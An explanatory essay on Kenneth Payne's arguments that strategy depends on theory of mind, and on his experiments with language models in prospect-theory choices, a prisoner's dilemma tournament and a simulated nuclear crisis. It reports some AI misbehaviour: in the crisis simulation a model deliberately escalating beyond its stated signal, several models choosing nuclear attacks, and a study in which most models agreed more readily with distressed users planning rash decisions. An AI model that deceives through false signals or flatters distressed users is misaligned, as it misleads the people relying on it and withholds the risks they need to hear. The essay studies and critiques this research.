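# Kenneth Payne on whether AI can have theory of mind and strategic empathy

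## Why Payne says strategy depends on reading other minds

Kenneth Payne is a political psychologist and Professor of Strategy at King's College London. His books include *Strategy, Evolution, and War* (2018), on how the human mind came to make military strategy and how AI may change it, and *I, Warbot* (2021), on AI in combat. He argues that strategy depends on reading other minds, because a leader who threatens, bargains or attacks has to judge what other people believe, want and will do next. In *Minds Make Strategy* (2021), he wrote that AI did not attempt this. He has since revised that view for large language models, which are AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text to interpret and produce language.

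### Theory of mind, empathy and strategic empathy

Theory of mind, which some psychologists call mentalising or mindreading, is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use them to predict behaviour. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ToM4AI 2026*, describe it as essential for such predictions. The standard test for children is to have them make a prediction.

In the best-known version of this false-belief test, a child watches a short play with two dolls. Sally puts a marble in a basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, the child is asked where she will look for it. The child saw the switch and knows the marble is in the box. To answer correctly, the child has to keep that knowledge apart from Sally's, work out that Sally missed the switch, infer that she still believes the marble is in the basket, and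 predict that she will look there. Most children under about four say "the box". The test uses a false belief because if Anne had left the marble alone, a child could answer correctly by pointing to where it was, without considering what Sally believes.

In *Will machines make strategy?*, an essay for Engelsberg Ideas, Payne calls the recognition that others can be mistaken "an essential cornerstone of strategy". An army acts on what its commanders believe about the battlefield, and they may be wrong. A general who leaves his campfires burning and marches off in the dark wants the enemy to believe his army is still there and guard the wrong place, much as Sally looks in the wrong place, the basket, in the false-belief test.

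Empathy is sensing or imagining another's state of mind, which humans do partly through their own emotions. A child can pass the false-belief test without feeling anything on Sally's behalf, so theory of mind can operate without empathy, though in people the two usually work together. *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (2024) lists empathy among the abilities that theory of mind makes possible. Payne does not distinguish the two very strictly, and in *Minds Make Strategy* he writes of "empathy or theory of mind" as if the terms were interchangeable.

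Strategic empathy has a narrower purpose: understanding how an adversary or ally sees a situation in order to deal with them well. It does not imply sympathy. An American president could understand why Moscow wanted missiles in Cuba and still insist that they be removed. Responsible Statecraft's *How did we avoid a Cuban Missile 'Armageddon'?* (2022) uses the phrase this way to describe John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev's ability to understand each other in October 1962. Payne usually writes of "empathy", "theory of mind" and "mind-reading", so strategic empathy is best taken as a wider term for what he describes. King's College London's profile, *Professor Kenneth Payne*, lists his current research as the role of empathy and personality in strategy, with the Kennedy administration as the case.

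Payne finds the idea in the oldest strategic writing. He quotes the ancient Chinese theorist Sun Tzu, who promised that a commander who knows himself and his enemy will not lose in a hundred battles, to show the value of understanding other people in war. In a 2021 interview with the Carnegie Council, Payne's own list of strategy's questions also covered both the opponent and oneself. He asked what the other side is thinking, what it intends and how hard it will fight to hold what it has, and then added, "What do I want, even?"

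### From trust to coalitions and deception

Payne traces the human ability to read other minds to small groups of people who depended on one another and had to know whom to trust. A companion might share food and mind the children, or might take the food and run when a fight began. People who could read intentions chose better partners and caught cheats sooner. Payne draws on the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, who found that primates with a larger neocortex (the outer part of the brain) live in larger social groups. Extending this relationship to humans gives a group size of about 150. On this theory, humans use the extra brain capacity largely to keep track of one another's changing status and sexual relationships.

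Dunbar holds that language emerged so that people could gossip about other minds. Gossip lets a person learn that a stranger is unreliable without having to be let down first. Payne (2018) writes in *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for the journal *Survival*, that a cognitive explosion some 100,000 years ago brought rich social interaction, language, self-reflection, empathy and the ability to make tools, which he calls "the foundations of human strategy".

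Big brains go with big groups, and in *Strategy, Evolution, and War* Payne argues that war made big groups advantageous. He supports this with arithmetic from Frederick Lanchester, who published mathematical laws of combat in 1916. A group's fighting power grows in proportion to its numbers in separate duels, but with the square of its numbers when fighters can gang up on an opponent, as in a melee. If 100 fighters meet 50 of equal skill and fight to the finish in a series of duels, each side loses 50 and the larger group has 50 left. In a melee, the larger group loses only about 13 and has about 87 left, the square root of 100² − 50². Payne presents this as an abstraction and does not expect real battles to match it, but it shows why early humans who could assemble a larger band would have had a disproportionate advantage.

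But a larger band includes people who are not close relatives, and each of them would do better to hang back and let the others take the risks. In a talk at Oxford, *Strategy Evolves from apes to Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Payne drew on the scholars Samuel Bowles and Peter Turchin to argue that war was frequent enough to weed out uncooperative people and to make group members watch one another for shirking. He sees a trace of this in experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does. People tend to cooperate even when they play a stranger only once and can't build a reputation. They also cheat, and Payne noted that students in the psychologist Dan Ariely's experiments persuaded themselves that they hadn't. A cheat who believes he is honest is presumably harder to spot, which makes the ability to read him more valuable.

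In *Strategy, Evolution, and War*, his review of the book for Strategic Studies Quarterly, Aaron Cross writes that Payne recognises two basic ways to win, which are mass (assembling a larger group than the adversary) and deception combined with surprise. Humans needed theory of mind for both, because a coalition holds only if its members can judge one another's aims, and a trick works only if the trickster understands what the enemy expects. The stronger side can often rely on mass, but Payne thinks strategy gets "really interesting" on the weaker side, which has to make up for its smaller numbers with surprise, deception, fortification and manoeuvre.

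### Imperfect but good enough

In the Engelsberg Ideas essay, Payne describes human mind-reading as a blend of instinctive empathy and conscious reflection, shaped by emotion and deeper motives. We see others "refracted through ourselves". This makes the process quick but fragile. Stress and anger undermine empathy, and so does anything that sharpens the line between one's own group and strangers, as war does. Payne's books also describe biases such as the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining what other people do by their personality and overlooking their situation. A government that makes this error will mistake a precaution its rival took out of fear for proof of aggression.

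Past events also affect how people read other minds. During the Cuban crisis, Robert Kennedy warned his brother that a surprise American attack would be another Pearl Harbor, while the Air Force chief Curtis LeMay thought anything less would repeat the appeasement of Hitler at Munich.

Payne nevertheless calls this mind-reading "good enough for useful action", judging it by whether it helped people survive. If people's prospects depended on belonging to a group, it made sense for them to value the opinions of similar people over a colder appraisal of the evidence, even if it made their judgments less accurate. Payne takes his model of a strategist who works this way from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of the Napoleonic era, whom he called "a proto-psychologist" in the Carnegie Council interview. Clausewitz's "genius" commander decides well, and almost unconsciously, amid danger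 and confusion and with poor information. Clausewitz could not explain how the commander does this because the science did not yet exist.

Payne also gives a psychological reading of Clausewitz's dictum that defence is stronger than attack. People hate losing what they have more than they enjoy gaining something new, so they take greater risks to keep it. If that is right, predicting how hard an enemy will fight requires knowing what they consider already theirs, which can't be learned by counting tanks. The enemy may not have decided this either. Payne observes that people often discover what they want, and how badly, only after fighting begins.

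### Chimpanzees and the rational strategist

This view competes with an older one, in which a strategist works out the payoffs and picks the best move. Some nuclear theorists of the 1950s and 1960s hoped to use game theory to manage nuclear weapons this way. Payne grants that Kennedy was deliberate and calculating in the Cuban missile crisis, but finds little resemblance between what Kennedy did and the abstract rationality of the models.

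His favourite evidence against the models comes from apes. In the Oxford talk he described a 2014 experiment in which two chimpanzees sat back to back and each chose a shape. One won if the shapes matched, the other if they differed. Game theory gives an exact but unintuitive solution. If the matcher earns three sweets for matching on circles and one for matching on squares, an opponent who chose each shape half the time would let the matcher profit by always playing circles. The opponent should instead choose circles one time in four, because a one-in-four chance of three sweets is worth the same to the matcher as a three-in-four chance of one. Chimpanzees came very close to this optimum and adjusted quickly when the experimenters changed the payoffs, while humans did far worse.

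Payne thinks the chimpanzees respond to the rewards, while the humans try to guess what their opponent is thinking, which only hinders them in so narrow a game. He does not conclude that chimpanzees are better strategists. His explanation is plausible, but the choices alone cannot confirm it, since people might play badly for other reasons. The case does show that theory of mind is not an advantage in every contest. Payne therefore has to argue that real strategy differs from a matching game because opponents communicate, bluff, form alliances and change what they are fighting about.

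Payne also sees no sharp divide between chimpanzee and human strategy. The primatologist Frans de Waal, in *Chimpanzee Politics*, had concluded that chimpanzees think strategically but by instinct. Payne objected that chimpanzees have some grasp of others' intentions, and that humans also make a good deal of strategy by instinct. Chimpanzees patrol their neighbours' territory, attack when the odds are roughly ten to one in their favour and slip away when they are not. One community destroyed another this way over several years. This is concentration of force, and it apparently takes little reflection on the enemy's mind. Payne thinks humans differ in how they intuit what others want, communicate on that basis and plan for an imagined future.

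### Greer's objection

Tanner Greer, who writes on East Asian strategic thought, put the main objection to the evolutionary story in his Strategy Bridge review, *#Reviewing The Psychology of Strategy & Strategy, Evolution, and War*. If war shaped the human mind, there should have been plenty of war while the mind was evolving. Archaeologists find ample evidence of war in the Mesolithic, the period after the last ice age, but much less in the Pleistocene, when humans first evolved. War is also not universal among the societies that anthropologists have studied. Douglas Fry has listed 70 without violent conflict between groups, and other surveys estimate that 10 to 15 per cent of foraging societies had no experience of war when anthropologists reached them. Greer judges that Payne "mostly ignores these issues".

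The thin Pleistocene record is a bigger problem for Payne than Greer's percentages. A pressure can shape a species without affecting every community, and Greer's percentages still leave a large majority of foraging societies that did know war. Few remains survive from the Pleistocene, so the lack of evidence for war cannot show that early humans lived in peace, but it doesn't support Payne's argument either. In the Oxford talk, Payne cited figures from the Oxford researcher Max Roser: 1,450 violent deaths per 100,000 people in one hunter-gatherer community in California, against 0.33 battle deaths per 100,000 for the whole world in 2007. However, the Californian figure comes from the 1840s, more than eleven thousand years after the Pleistocene ended.

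The gap also affects the rest of the argument. Greer adds in a note that safety in numbers, which Payne cites as a benefit of larger groups, cannot explain why so few people desert when the fighting starts. The answer Payne took from Bowles and Turchin would explain this only if war was already common, which is the point in dispute.

Shaffer (2019), in a review also titled *Strategy, Evolution, and War*, credits Payne with admitting that his argument is speculative. Greer, in the post *Psychology Makes the Strategist* on his blog The Scholar's Stage, is "extremely sympathetic" to the approach but says the books prove very little, as Payne himself admits. By the time of his Engelsberg Ideas essay, Payne was less definite about how mind-reading evolved. It might have evolved for hunting large animals together, for raising helpless infants and deciding who could be trusted to look after them,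 or for banding together against violent males. He calls all of these plausible, and in each the individual still has to know whom to trust.

Even if Greer is right that war did little to form the human mind, strategy still depends on reading other minds. A feint works only if it gives the enemy a false belief, and an ally's promise is only as reliable as the ally's intentions, which one has to infer. This is true of any contest between agents who act on beliefs, whether theory of mind came from ancient warfare, childcare or culture. Greer accepts as much when he writes that even readers allergic to evolutionary psychology will struggle to dismiss Payne's larger framework.

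Qi and Vul offer some independent support in *Adaptive Behavior in Variable Games Requires Theory of Mind*. They argue that the interactions game theorists usually study are too simple to require theory of mind, since cooperation can emerge without it, but that variable games do require it. The chimpanzees' matching game, with its two shapes and known rewards, is one of the simple kind. A crisis between states is much more variable, because the players, the stakes and the available moves keep changing.

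The strength of this conclusion depends on how strategy is defined. In the 2018 book, Payne defines it as "the purposeful use of violence for political ends" and counts some chimpanzee raids as strategy, so its simplest forms evidently require very little mind-reading. The defensible claim is that human strategy, with its coalitions of strangers, threats and deceptions, needs theory of mind. Because this claim is about what the task requires, it doesn't imply that the strategist must have evolved or must feel anything.

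## Why Payne changed his mind about machines

In principle, then, a machine could make strategy. Until the end of 2021, Payne thought no existing machine came close, because AI had become powerful without ever having to model anyone else's beliefs.

### Tactics for machines, strategy for humans

In his 2018 *Survival* article, Payne called AI "neither embodied nor encultured". It had no body or emotions and had not grown up among people. Its strengths were finding patterns in large amounts of data and searching through possible moves, both far faster than a human.

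His example of how far this can go is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Go has too many possible positions for a computer to check them all, so AlphaGo used neural networks to guide its search by picking out promising moves and estimating who was ahead. In the Engelsberg Ideas essay, Payne recalls Lee's anguished glance at the man across the board, who was only there to move the machine's pieces. Lee could learn nothing about the next move from his face. AlphaGo could choose its moves from the board alone, without any information about what Lee believed.

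Poker is a harder case, since players hide their cards and bluff. In *Minds Make Strategy*, Payne still classed it among the "toy universes" in which AI can predict what comes next. The best poker programs of the time bluffed at close to the mathematically ideal rate, much as the chimpanzees chose circles in the matching game. Bluffing at that rate leaves an opponent no pattern to exploit, so the program can deceive without considering what the opponent is thinking. But the calculation depends on a known deck and fixed rules. In a war, nobody can list all the moves open to the other side, and the stakes change as the fighting goes on. Payne concluded that AI, which made "no attempt to understand the minds of other actors", was less able to gauge intentions in war.

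This led him to a division of labour. Salisbury (2021), in *Warbots*, a review of *I, Warbot*, reports that Payne explained this division using the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's account of creativity. Machines are excellent at exploring possibilities within set limits, but they can't change the limits. A strategist may have to change them, for instance by settling for a different aim when the original one proves too costly. Salisbury concludes that armed forces should consider AI for tactics, such as finding tanks in satellite images, and leave strategy to people.

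In the November 2021 interview with the Carnegie Council, Payne said machines struggle with the questions strategy raises about the opponent and oneself, because answering them takes creativity, imagination and empathy. He expected humans to keep a role in strategy "for the duration of my lifetime". He said there had to be a "firebreak" somewhere below the level of strategy, at which people took over from algorithms, but he could not say where it was.

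A machine would also need to understand its own side. Payne's second rule for a "warbot" was that it should understand his intentions and work creatively to achieve them. This is difficult when he may not know them himself until the fighting starts. A government may decide to fight over an insult that a machine indifferent to prestige would ignore. Commanders, in turn, can use empathy to guess how a human subordinate will behave, but it is a poor guide to a machine that thinks differently.

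This position's weak point was its evidence, which came mostly from game-playing programs, image recognition and weapons. Payne claimed that AI made no attempt to understand minds, but that was not obviously true of GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI had released in 2020 and trained on what people write about one another.

### The argument from language

Payne soon changed his view. According to his biography at HCSS, a strategic studies institute in The Hague, he spoke at the first REAIM conference on military AI about language models "able to interpret and anticipate human decision-makers". The conference took place in February 2023, fifteen months after the interview and less than three months after the release of ChatGPT.

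Payne set out his reasons in *Will machines make strategy?*, which probably dates from the second half of 2023. The essay discusses GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March, and mentions as recent news that protesters in San Francisco stranded driverless cars that summer by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. An audio version, *Kenneth Payne asks*, followed in November 2024.

The essay starts from the idea that one way to model other minds is to think as they do. AI researchers first tried this with formal logic, and in the 1980s with "expert systems", programs that stored specialists' knowledge as rules and failed on anything new. But people don't think like logicians, since they overrate their abilities and favour evidence for what they already believe. Payne thought programmers had little hope of writing such habits into a machine one by one, because the habits work together in the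 brain.

Language offered a way round this. Payne regards language as itself a mental shortcut, since words sort the world into categories and connect them. He adds Dunbar's theory that language began as gossip about other minds. If that is right, he argues, mastering language is to some degree the same as acquiring a mind. A model that learns to produce human text has to learn how people explain one another, and so absorbs some of their psychology.

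Dunbar's theory is the most disputable step in the argument, but the argument doesn't need it. Novels, letters and diplomatic histories are full of people working out what others believe and want, whatever language was originally for. A model that has to predict the next words of a story in which Sally comes back for her marble will do better if it keeps track of what she saw. A bigger difficulty is that a plausible account of someone's motives is easier to write than a correct one, and training on text rewards plausibility. Text also omits much of human mind-reading, such as the sudden unease that makes someone distrust a stranger before they can say why.

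Payne writes that machines take "a rather different approach" from people to understanding other minds. A person who imagines a rival's humiliation may feel a little of it, while a language model works from what many people wrote after imagining such things. Its explanations can therefore resemble human ones. AlphaGo, by contrast, had no theory of mind. It is hard to tell from the outside whether a fluent paragraph about an enemy's fears reflects a working model of his beliefs or paraphrases people who had one.

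### Ukraine, Cicero and the early tests

Payne's own evidence came from a conversation with a language model whose training data ended in the summer of 2021. He asked it how probable a Russian invasion of Ukraine was, and suggested it use the scale that British intelligence uses for its assessments. In nine of ten runs it answered "likely", which Payne gives as 60 to 79 per cent. One of its reasons was Vladimir Putin's character, which it described as defensive, sensitive to slights, secretive and manipulative. This matched the description by Fiona Hill, an American specialist on Russia, but the model also suggested that Hill might be oversimplifying him. Payne took this as a sign that it was doing more than repeating her.

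Many human analysts did worse. They foresaw that a full-scale invasion would badly hurt Russia, so they expected Moscow to hold back. They underestimated how much harm Moscow was willing to accept, a mistake they might have avoided by considering Putin's character.

Still, the test shows very little about forecasting. It is one case, and Payne chose it after he knew the outcome. A model that answered "likely" about every tense border would have done just as well. Judging the result would require testing the model on similar crises that did not lead to invasion, or knowing how often such crises end in war. The ten runs repeat one forecast, so they measure only how consistently the model answered. The model's training data may also have contained strong hints, since it ended after Russia began massing troops near Ukraine in March 2021.

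A similar experiment, reported in *Forecasting Geopolitical Conflicts Using GPT-3 AI* (Jungwirth and Haluza, 2023), gave a different answer. The researchers asked a version of GPT-3 with training data to June 2021 for possible futures of the conflict, and avoided the word "war" in the question. The model gave a 40 per cent chance to Russia keeping the territory it held, 30 per cent to a peace agreement, 20 per cent to full-scale war and 10 per cent to a peace imposed from outside. These add up to 100 per cent, as if only one could happen, but by January 2023 the researchers judged that both the continued occupation and the war had happened. The two experiments used different questions and perhaps different models, so they don't show which forecast was better founded, but their different results make "the model predicted the invasion" too simple a summary of what language models of that period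 could do.

Payne's other main example was Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022 to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in private and can break their promises. Cicero combined a language model with a planning engine of the kind used in chess and Go. The engine predicted the other players' moves from the board and the conversation, and the language model wrote messages to suit the plan. Payne noted that its online opponents apparently didn't realise they were playing a machine. Unlike AlphaGo, Cicero had to work out what people intended from what they told it, but it did so with an engine designed for one game with a fixed list of moves.

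He also cited studies in which GPT-4 passed false-belief tests like Sally's and language models beat people at estimating how fictional characters would feel. These results were striking in 2023, but Sally's story and its variants appear in many textbooks, so a model could have learned the usual answer. The models are now several generations old, so the results are of historical interest.

### What Payne did not concede

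Payne dropped his claim that machines make no attempt to read minds, but he still thinks they lack feeling and embodied thought. For humans, he writes, meaning usually has some connection to the body and "an emotional hue", and a language model has neither a body nor emotions. He is also sure that "these machines are not conscious".

That certainty is hard to reconcile with his belief that consciousness emerged specifically to track other minds. If machines can now track minds to some extent, one might expect them to be conscious, or else doubt that the task needs consciousness. Payne answers that language is only one part of subjective experience. The two beliefs are compatible if evolution used consciousness to track minds and engineers found a way to do some of the same work without it. This explains how a machine might read minds without being conscious, but it doesn't establish that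 the machine isn't conscious, and Payne offers no test that would.

Payne has kept this distinction in his later work. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), he writes that the models in his nuclear crisis simulation "understand that strategy is psychology" but showed little horror at the prospect of all-out nuclear war.

Payne also kept some of his practical caution. In the essay he accepts that models lack imagination and sometimes contradict themselves, and he hopes nobody is seriously proposing to hand geopolitical decisions to machines. In 2021 he had expected people to remain in charge of strategy because machines couldn't do it. By the time he wrote the essay, his reason was more that he thought it wise to keep people in charge.

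### Whether human biases come with language

If models absorb human psychology from text, they should also pick up human biases. Payne (2025) tested this in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* using prospect theory. The theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, holds that people take more risks when they feel they are losing than when they feel they are ahead. In 2018 Payne had said that AI was free of this tendency, and he gave this as a reason why AI would reverse Clausewitz's dictum and favour attack over defence.

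Payne gave five models a choice between a certain gain of half a point, a 50 per cent chance of one point, and a 25 per cent chance of two. Each option is worth half a point on average, so someone who cared only about the average would have no preference. The models were GPT-4o and o3 from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning. Each model saw seven scenarios, one of them a French translation of another. Each scenario had one version that stressed losses and one that stressed gains, and each model saw each version 25 times, for a total of 1,750 decisions.

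Payne scored the safe option 0, the middle one 1 and the riskiest 2. He then subtracted the average score in the gain version from the average in the loss version. A positive result, up to 2, means a model took more risks when losing, as prospect theory predicts.

| Scenario | Chose a risky option when losing | Chose a risky option when gaining | Difference in risk score, lowest to highest model |
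|---|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 92% | 11% | +1.40 to +1.84 |
| Border dispute | 75% | 32% | +0.24 to +0.64 |
| Maritime crisis | 76% | 45% | +0.23 to +0.44 |
| Border dispute in French | 75% | 60% | −0.16 to +0.45 |
| Trade route | 12% | 18% | −0.36 to +0.08 |
| Business merger | 34% | 38% | −0.24 to +0.12 |
| Career change | 12% | 57% | −0.60 to −0.37 |

The models behaved as prospect theory predicts in the border dispute and the maritime crisis, and did the opposite when choosing a career. Payne concludes that the bias depends on the kind of story, because people talk about sport, war and careers in different ways and the models have learned all of these ways. He writes in his abstract that military scenarios produced far larger effects than civilian ones, but the championship game, a civilian scenario, produced by far the largest effect.

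That game is also the least convincing evidence of bias. In the gain version, the score is level with two minutes left, so a guaranteed half-point lead is very attractive. In the loss version, the team is 15 points behind, so half a point is useless. A sensible coach would treat these situations differently, and GPT-4o gave roughly this reason for gambling. A strict test of framing changes only the description of the situation. The border and maritime scenarios come closer to this, since the same troops or ships occupy the same disputed area in both versions. They are better evidence for Payne, even though their effects are smaller. But across the three geopolitical scenarios in English, the models chose the most extreme option only once in about 720 valid decisions.

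To test whether the wording caused the bias, Payne gave GPT-4o and o3 the same choice as pure mathematics, for another 800 decisions. When the models could call the options equal, o3 did so every time and GPT-4o did so in 196 of 200 cases. When they had to choose, both took the certain option in every valid answer, whether the problem involved gains or losses. Payne infers that the bias comes from language. However, o3's working uses a rule, apparently supplied by the problem itself, that a point lost counts exactly as much as a point gained. That rule excludes loss aversion, so the result shows that the models could follow the mathematics but is weaker evidence about where the bias comes from.

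The samples are also small. *Sticks and Stones*, by Joshi, Sharma and colleagues, criticises claims about model behaviour that rest on fewer than 50 observations per condition, and Payne's worded scenarios had 25 for each model. The difference in the championship game is so large that this hardly matters, but in the maritime crisis the effect was statistically significant for only three of the five models.

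A larger study supports the basic finding. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, collected 11,519 choices from six models, presenting each scenario in both gain and loss wording. When the models had no extra information about the options, they chose the safe one 27 to 79 percentage points less often under loss wording than gain wording. Among 198 students who saw the same scenarios, the gap was 19 points when they had read little or no extra information. The comparison is rough because the students always answered the gain questions first, but it suggests that models can exaggerate a human bias as well as copy it.

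This matters for mind-reading because a strategist who shares an opponent's habits can predict him by asking what he himself would do. A model that has learned human attitudes to risk might predict people in the same way. But if it exaggerates those attitudes, it will overestimate how much a losing opponent would gamble. Payne's experiment can't settle this because he asked the models only to make their own choices, not to predict anyone else's.

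Emotional language affects models too. Payne cited a study in his essay in which anxious wording made a model's later judgments more racist and ageist. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) tested six commercial models on users about to make a rash decision, such as giving up work to write full-time on a side income of about $75 a month. The facts stayed the same, but in one version the user also expressed distress. Five of the six models became more likely to endorse the decision, while Claude Opus showed no significant change. A model can evidently respond to someone's feelings without having any itself, but these five responded by agreeing more readily with people who needed to hear the risks. Strategic empathy requires more, because a strategist has to understand how someone feels and still judge independently how to respond.

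## How well models read an opponent's intentions

Payne gave the models an opponent to read in two experiments, a game theory tournament in 2025 and a simulated nuclear crisis in 2026, but not in the prospect theory experiment.

### The prisoner's dilemma tournament

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) had models play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly against the same opponent. In each round, both players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they earn 3 points each, and if both defect, they earn 1 each. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Because the game repeats, a player can punish an opponent's defection in later rounds.

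Whether a player should fear retaliation for defecting depends on how long the match is likely to last. Each match had a fixed chance of ending after every round, with a limit of 30 rounds. Suppose the opponent cooperates until the player defects, then defects in every later round. Always cooperating earns 3 points a round, while always defecting earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each round after that. If the chance of ending is 10 per cent, cooperating earns about 29 points on average and defecting about 14. At 25 per cent, the averages are 12 and 8. At 75 per cent, defecting does better, averaging 5.3 points against 4 for cooperating.

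Six of the seven tournaments began with two copies each of twelve players: an OpenAI model, a Google model and ten simple programs. The programs included Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move, and Random, which in effect tosses a coin. Every player played all the others, then high scorers gained copies and low scorers lost them, and the new population played again. The models received the moves so far and the odds of the match ending, and they wrote a short reason before each of their 31,949 decisions. They were small even by 2025 standards, and included GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku.

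The models were competitive in most conditions. They differed most when matches had a 75 per cent chance of ending. In those matches, Gemini cooperated 2 per cent of the time and grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16, while GPT-4o mini cooperated 96 per cent of the time and was eliminated by the third phase.

Payne and Alloui-Cros then had two language models classify a tenth of the written reasons. Where the classifiers agreed, Gemini had mentioned the length of the match in about 95 per cent of its reasons and the OpenAI models in 76 per cent. Both sets of models discussed the opponent in about three quarters. But the classifiers used different standards for what counts as modelling an opponent. The stricter one required a hypothesis about what kind of player the opponent was, and found one in 73 per cent of reasons. The looser one accepted any reason that responded to the opponent's earlier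 moves, and counted 85.5 per cent. Its standard would include even the reasoning behind Tit for Tat, a strategy that only copies the opponent's last move.

Most of these opponents had no beliefs or intentions. A model that recognises Tit for Tat has identified a pattern that many books on game theory describe. One OpenAI model attributed "some willingness to cooperate" to Random, a strategy that chooses its moves by chance.

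In the shortest matches, Gemini discussed its opponent in only 30 per cent of its reasons. Payne and Alloui-Cros take this as further evidence of strategic thinking, since a player gains little from understanding an opponent it will play only briefly. Another possible explanation is that Gemini usually had no earlier moves by its opponent to discuss. When three in four matches end after one round, about three quarters of all decisions are opening moves.

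### The nuclear crisis simulation

In the second experiment, the models faced opponents that could plan and mislead. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Nine games had no deadline and could run to 40 turns, while the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

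Players chose from an escalation ladder, an ordered list of moves that Payne adapted from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. Its 30 rungs run from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each rung a value between −95 and 1,000 for scoring, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. Each turn, a player declared an intended move (its signal) and chose its actual move (its action), and the two could differ.

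Both sides moved at once, so neither could wait to see what the other did. Before moving, each model went through three stages:

1. **Reflection.** It assessed the situation, the opponent's credibility and its own ability to forecast.
2. **Forecast.** It named the rung it expected the opponent to choose, with a level of confidence and a reason.
3. **Decision.** It chose its signal and action, and explained how the action fitted the forecast.

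Nuclear-level actions also carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident, which pushed the action one to three rungs higher. Only the player who suffered the accident knew about it.

This design improves on the tournament because the models committed themselves to predictions that Payne could check.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Payne reports two main measures, average error and bias. Suppose a player forecasts 100, 250 and 175 on three turns, and its opponent plays 250, 175 and 250. The forecasts miss by 150, 75 and 75 points, so the average error is 100. Bias includes the direction of each miss. The opponent went 150 above the forecast, then 75 below, then 75 above, so the bias is +50. A positive bias means the player expected more restraint than its opponent showed.

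| Forecaster | Forecasts (approx.) | Average error | Bias | Within 50 points | Too low by 200 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 190 | 85 | −6 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 280 | 97 | +43 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 180 | 149 | −55 | 51% | 8% |

GPT-5.2 tended to expect too much restraint from its opponents, and Gemini too much aggression. Claude made the smallest errors and showed neither tendency. Payne concludes that the models were "generally accurate predictors", though sometimes catastrophically wrong.

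The figures are hard to interpret, partly because the rungs of the escalation ladder are unevenly spaced. Payne counts a forecast within 50 points as exact, but all eleven rungs of conventional escalation lie between 3 and 100. A forecast of border incursions (50) would therefore count as exact even if the opponent launched an all-out conventional war (100). Higher up, neighbouring rungs can be 150 points apart, so missing by one rung can count as a large error.

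The models also predicted different opponents. About 80 of GPT-5.2's 280 forecasts come from its game against itself, which lasted 40 turns without either side going above 125. That calm game must have lowered GPT-5.2's average error. We also can't tell from the figures how much worse the models forecast under a deadline, because the averages Payne's text gives for the open-ended games are the same ones his appendix gives for the whole tournament.

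The most important omission is that Payne reports no comparison between the models' predictions and a simple rule, such as "the opponent will do the same as last turn". A player can follow that rule without thinking about the opponent, and in a slow-moving crisis it will often be nearly right. An average error of 85 would be impressive if the rule's error were 150, but not if it were 60.

Two of the failures he describes suggest that the comparison with the rule would be worth making. In one game, GPT-5.2 had chosen major conventional operations turn after turn. Claude forecast the same for the final turn, but GPT-5.2 used a nuclear weapon. In another, GPT-5.2's previous action was worth 80 points and Gemini forecast 100, but GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign worth 725. In both cases the forecasting model did about as well as the rule. Someone who understood the opponent should beat the rule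 in cases like these, when a deadline gives the opponent a reason to change course.

### Projection and a missed warning

Projection means assuming that an opponent reasons as one does. Payne finds an example in GPT-5.2's reading of Claude. Once a crisis reached nuclear levels, Claude often went further than it had signalled, at least sometimes on purpose. In *Shall we play a game?*, Payne quotes Claude's explanation that a dramatic escalation would exploit its rival's expectation of restraint. GPT-5.2 attributed the overshooting to "poor self-calibration", reasoning that Claude either misjudged how its moves would look or could not control its own escalation. According to Payne, GPT-5.2 made this mistake because it valued consistency and could not conceive of a player being inconsistent by choice.

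GPT-5.2 had some reason to suspect that Claude had poor control of its actions. Accidents occurred on 46 turns of the tournament, and opponents never learned which moves were accidental. In one game between these two models, an accident had escalated one of Claude's actions by the fifth turn. GPT-5.2's mistake was to leave out deception as a third possibility.

In a different game, GPT-5.2 had repeatedly made nuclear threats without carrying them out. Gemini wrote that this "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a real strategic strike, but it forecast only another nuclear threat. The game ended that turn in all-out nuclear war. Payne writes that Gemini saw the danger but could not build it into its forecast.

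GPT-5.2 had chosen only a "Final Nuclear Warning", worth 950 points, which an accident raised to all-out war, worth 1,000. Gemini's forecast was worth 350, so it badly underestimated how far GPT-5.2 would go, but it correctly expected a threat rather than a strike. Gemini could not have foreseen the accident even if it had understood GPT-5.2 perfectly. A fairer test of mind-reading would compare each forecast with the move the opponent chose, before any accident changed it.

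### The claim of "rich theory of mind"

Payne says the models showed "rich theory of mind". *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) sets a standard for this based only on how an agent behaves. An agent has functional theory of mind if it acts as though it has beliefs about what others know and want, updates them as evidence comes in, and uses them to make decisions. The models in Payne's study wrote detailed accounts of their opponents and referred to them when choosing moves. They were much weaker at updating those accounts, especially when a deadline changed what the opponent stood to lose.

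He also says that the models produced their strategic assessments "unprompted", but his appendix contradicts this. Every turn, the reflection stage included questions, headed "Opponent Assessment (Theory of Mind)", about how well the opponent predicted the player's moves, judged its credibility and understood its own abilities. The models supplied the answers, but Payne had told them to think about the other side's mind.

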